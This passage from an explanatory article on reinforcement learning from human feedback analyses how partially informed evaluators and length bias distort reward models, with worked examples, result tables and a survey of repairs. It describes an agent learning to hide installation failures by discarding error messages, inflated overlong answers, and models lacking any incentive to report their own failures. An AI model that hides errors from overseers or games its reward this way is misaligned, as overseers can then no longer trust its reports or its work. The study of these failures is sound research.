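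In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent set the command to discard error messages. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. The true value is 10 for each, but the feedback would fit equally well if a success were worth 0 with normal logging and 20 with error messages discarded. If the installation succeeds half of the time, those values make discarding error messages worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 and normal logging worth −2.5. The agent would then learn to hide its failures, even if the learner used an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs.

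The two kinds of success look identical to the evaluator, so more comparisons wouldn't help. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF.

They tried the repair in the four simulated cases in which ordinary training had failed. The learner now received the synthetic evaluator's beliefs.

| Case | Without beliefs | With beliefs | Average E- after the repair |
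| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | 0 |
| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Try it with normal logging | Stop | 5.4 |
| NumPy, trust 0.9 | Stop | Install quietly | 0.25 |
| NumPy, trust 0.1 | Install verbosely | Install quietly | 2.25 |

The repair produced the best policy in three of the four cases. In the CUDA case where it worked, the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute the result to luck. The theory explains only the two NumPy successes.

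The last column of the table shows that the evaluator still can't see that the repaired agent does better work. For the distrustful NumPy user, switching from verbose to quiet installation raises the true return from 1.5 to 2 but lowers the apparent return from 1.5 to −0.25. A company that tested the repaired agent by asking this user to rate it would conclude that the repair had made the agent worse.

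### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

Nobody knows exactly how much an evaluator trusts silence. Suppose the true value is 0.1 but the designers assume 0.2. They infer that a quiet success is worth 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Quiet installation then appears to be worth 0.75, while verbose installation still appears to be worth 1.5, so the agent goes back to producing the long log. In this example, the repair fails whenever the assumed trust exceeds 0.125.

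Assuming too little trust instead makes the agent attempt installations that are too likely to fail. At an assumed trust of 0.05, a quiet success appears to be worth 10. The agent still installs quietly, but it will attempt an installation with a 12 per cent chance of success. An attempt is only worthwhile when that chance is above about 17 per cent.

Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs, measured by a number ρ, has limited effects when the ambiguity is zero. In their robustness theorem, the learner picks the return function whose predicted apparent returns are closest to the evaluator's actual apparent returns. The error in the inferred return is then at most the product of ρ, the size of the true return, and a factor that depends on the evaluator's beliefs. They derive a similar limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be.

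The factor can be large when the user's trust is low. If the user's trust is 0.9 and the designers assume it is 1, they infer a value of 4.5 for a quiet success instead of 5, and quiet installation still scores higher, at 1.75 to 1.5. The same error of 0.1 made the repair fail for the user with a trust of 0.1. Someone who distrusts silence reveals little about how much they would value a quiet success, so the learner has to scale up a small signal, along with any error in it. This is a problem because distrustful evaluators are the ones who cause overjustification in this example.

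Beliefs also vary from person to person. For complicated tasks, a developer could use the feature-based model of Lang and Forré, which doesn't require a probability for every course of events.

The earlier example of the question about Rome and New York shows how this could work. Let V be the value of a correct answer and W the value of one unit of reading, with the useful explanation counting as one unit and the costly proof as four. The reader's confidence in each answer and its apparent return give two equations:

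0.70V + W = 6.5

0.95V + 4W = 7.5

The solution is V = 10 and W = −0.5. Both answers are correct, so the developer can score the useful explanation at 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the proof at 10 − 2 = 8, which reverses the reader's preference. Choices between answers show only differences in apparent return, so in practice the developer would need at least one more answer to compare.

Lang and Forré prove that this kind of inference succeeds if the actual features of every possible course of action can be written as a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believed they saw in the examples. Evaluators' beliefs have to vary enough for this, but they don't have to be correct about each example. If a harmful feature can occur but no evaluator ever believes it is present, their feedback can't show how bad it is.

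The developer's model of the evaluator doesn't have to be exact either, as long as it can express every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model could produce, a condition Lang and Forré call covering. Prior knowledge can also help. In one of their examples, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and an evaluator who sees the grid from below can't tell certain positions apart. The ambiguity disappears once the developer assumes that people don't care how the scene is rotated or reflected.

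To apply this to language models, Lang and Forré propose using a capable model's internal activations as the features. A second version of the model would imitate the evaluator's beliefs. To create it, the developer could give the model only what the evaluator saw, instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable copy from the same training run. The developer would fit a linear reward to the evaluator's feedback using the second version's activations, then apply that reward to the capable model's activations.

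They call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it. It assumes that the capable model can tell whether an answer is correct when the evaluator can't, and that the imitation shares the evaluator's blind spots. Even if both assumptions hold, the linear reward could pick up length as a shortcut, and training could still over-optimise that reward. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs addresses only misread choices. When it compensates for missing information, it takes that information from another source.

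### Correcting the reward for length

Length corrections target the shortcut, and they are easier to apply because a developer can measure an answer's length without knowing what anyone believes. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. If the reward model gives every extra token an undeserved 0.004, subtracting 0.004 removes the error. But in the example where the first 200 tokens were useful, the same subtraction removes all incentive to write them, and readers lose the 0.4 they would have gained.

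ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training uses both to predict people's choices but pushes the part of the score that correlates with length into the length output. The quality output then serves as the reward. This avoids having to guess the size of a length penalty, but it assumes that length and reward are linearly related.

Park and colleagues built a correction into DPO in the same year. Ordinary DPO explains each choice by a difference in reward, and moves the policy to match. The length-regularised version attributes part of the choice to length first:

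P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(λ × policy's shift towards A + α × extra length of A)

The shift is the change in the log-odds of A over B since the start of training. Suppose A is 100 tokens longer, people choose it 60 per cent of the time, and the developer sets α to 0.00405. Length then accounts for the whole preference, and the policy doesn't move. If people choose A 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about 1. Length accounts for 0.4 of that, and the policy learns from the remaining 0.6. But the developer has to choose α, and the experiments on DPO suggest that this kind of correction won't prevent over-optimisation.

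Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, estimate the shape of the length bias from data. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small network then learns to predict that model's score from an answer's length alone, which gives a curve of score against length. In the last stage, the reward model continues to learn from people's choices, with an added penalty when its scores correlate with the curve. The two models train alternately, so the curve is updated as the bias changes. The learned curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes falling slightly, so a straight line would have fit poorly.

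They compared their method with a length penalty, ODIN and an uncorrected reward model. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that the reward model predicted correctly. The last two columns are for policies trained with DPO on the reward models' choices. The win rate is against the model before DPO, as judged by GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's length correction.

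| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when they chose the shorter one | Tokens per answer | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The fitted curve shortened answers by almost a third and improved the win rate. In every 100 human choices, it made about four more mistakes where people had chosen the longer answer and about four fewer where they had chosen the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy came from no longer using length as a shortcut. Some of it probably did, since a model that always picked the longer answer would be right every time people had chosen the longer one. But people may have chosen some of those answers for their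 content, and the reward model may have stopped recognising that content. Nobody asked human readers which policy's answers they preferred.

Removing all correlation with length is also a questionable aim. Zhao and colleagues concede in their limitations section that people often prefer thorough explanations, and that some users ask for them. If good answers to hard questions need more words, a reward with no correlation with length will be too low for those answers. In 2025, Bu and colleagues tried varying the correction by prompt, using a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the weights in the reward.

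Causal methods try to remove the effect of length without removing the effect of whatever makes good answers long. Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed causal regularisation, which penalises a reward model during training if its internal representations of short and long answers are distributed differently. This penalty captures more forms of dependence on length than a correlation does, but it has the same weakness. If the longer answers in the data really are better, it discourages the model from representing the difference in quality.

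Counterfactual training pairs avoid this by holding the content fixed. The developer has a language model pad an answer with unneeded text, then adds both versions to the training data with the padded one marked as rejected. The reward model can then learn not to reward length alone, while still learning from other pairs to reward extra facts. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model this way for the five features they had studied, and its disagreement with people fell only from about 39 to 32 per cent. The method only works for features that the developer has thought of, and the rewriting model has to add text without adding information, because a useful example in the padded version would teach the reward model to reject useful examples.

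None of these methods gives the evaluator new information. That can have an odd result when an answer is long because readers doubt the short one. In the example about Rome, the reading burdens were 0.5 for the useful explanation, 2 for the proof and 1 for the persuasive wrong answer. Suppose the developer subtracts k times each answer's burden from its apparent return.

| k | Useful explanation | Costly proof | Persuasive wrong answer | Highest reward |
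| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7 | Costly proof |
| 0.75 | 6.13 | 6 | 6.25 | Persuasive wrong answer |
| 1.5 | 5.75 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Useful explanation |

A large penalty gives the right result here, but a moderate one, with k between 0.5 and 1, replaces an overlong correct answer with a shorter wrong one. So a developer tuning a length penalty has to check accuracy at every setting, and can't assume that a small penalty is better than none.

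### Giving evaluators better tools

When the evaluator lacks information, the repair is to provide it. In the NumPy case, a script could try to import the library after each run and add the result to the log that the evaluator sees. The evaluator could then tell a quiet success, worth 5, from a skipped step, so the agent would gain nothing from verbose output. The learner would also stop misreading the evaluator's choices, because its assumption that the evaluator saw everything relevant would be true.

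Checking answers to questions without a simple test requires other kinds of help, such as retrieved sources, a debate between two models, or a model that criticises the answer. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model, CriticGPT, to find errors in code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63 per cent of cases, but it also reported problems that did not exist. A false criticism gives a correct answer an undeserved low rating, and this kind of underestimate rewards a model for adding extra proof.

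Thorough checking is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgments based on complete information with many cheaper ones. The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives some reason to think that a small, well-checked sample could achieve much of the possible gain. In the earlier calculation, cutting a million comparisons to 10,000 lowered the ceiling on that gain by about 27 per cent. That reduction may be worth accepting if the 10,000 reflect true returns and the million reflect appearances. However, the actual gain may fall below the ceiling, and a small sample makes it easier for a reward model to learn a shortcut.

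Evaluators could also ask the model what it did. This would help only if the answers were reliable, and training on approval gives a model no incentive to report its own failures. Getting a model to report what its internal state indicates about the world, rather than what evaluators would like to hear, is an unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

If evaluators have better tools than users, training on the evaluators' choices can produce explanations that are too short for users. An evaluator who can look up latitudes in a database doesn't need to be persuaded that Rome is farther north than New York, and will prefer the one-word answer. A user without the database may doubt that answer and ignore it. The developer could give users the same tools, or ask evaluators to judge how useful an answer would be to someone who can't check it, though the second option brings back some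 of the guesswork that the tools removed.

Even when the evaluator is perfectly informed, a reward model can still learn that long answers are usually preferred, and training on that reward can make answers too long.

### Letting users ask for less

Some AI developers let people choose the length of answers instead of changing the reward. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave software developers a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. The setting changes the default length, but explicit instructions override it, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should still produce five paragraphs. According to Anthropic's 2025 prompting advice, its Claude 4.5 models default to saying less, and may go on to the next step after using a tool without summarising what they did. Anthropic recommends asking for a summary if one is wanted.

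Both companies have in effect given users the NumPy agent's verbose option. This makes sense because the right amount of evidence depends on the reader. Someone who would believe the useful explanation about Rome without the longer proof gains 1.5 by skipping it, but someone who would reject the explanation alone needs the proof, so no single default suits both.

But a brevity control doesn't repair any of the four faults. The reward that shaped the default is still in place and still affects people who never change the setting. Claude Opus 5 still over-explains in some conversations, even though its users can always ask for less.

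A shorter answer may also omit the wrong things. A model asked to be brief could cut an unneeded proof, which lowers the reading burden, or the only warning that the answer is uncertain, which raises E+. A developer could find out which happens by running the reader experiment proposed earlier for short and long answers at each setting. If low verbosity saved time and left readers equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, the text it removed was not useful.
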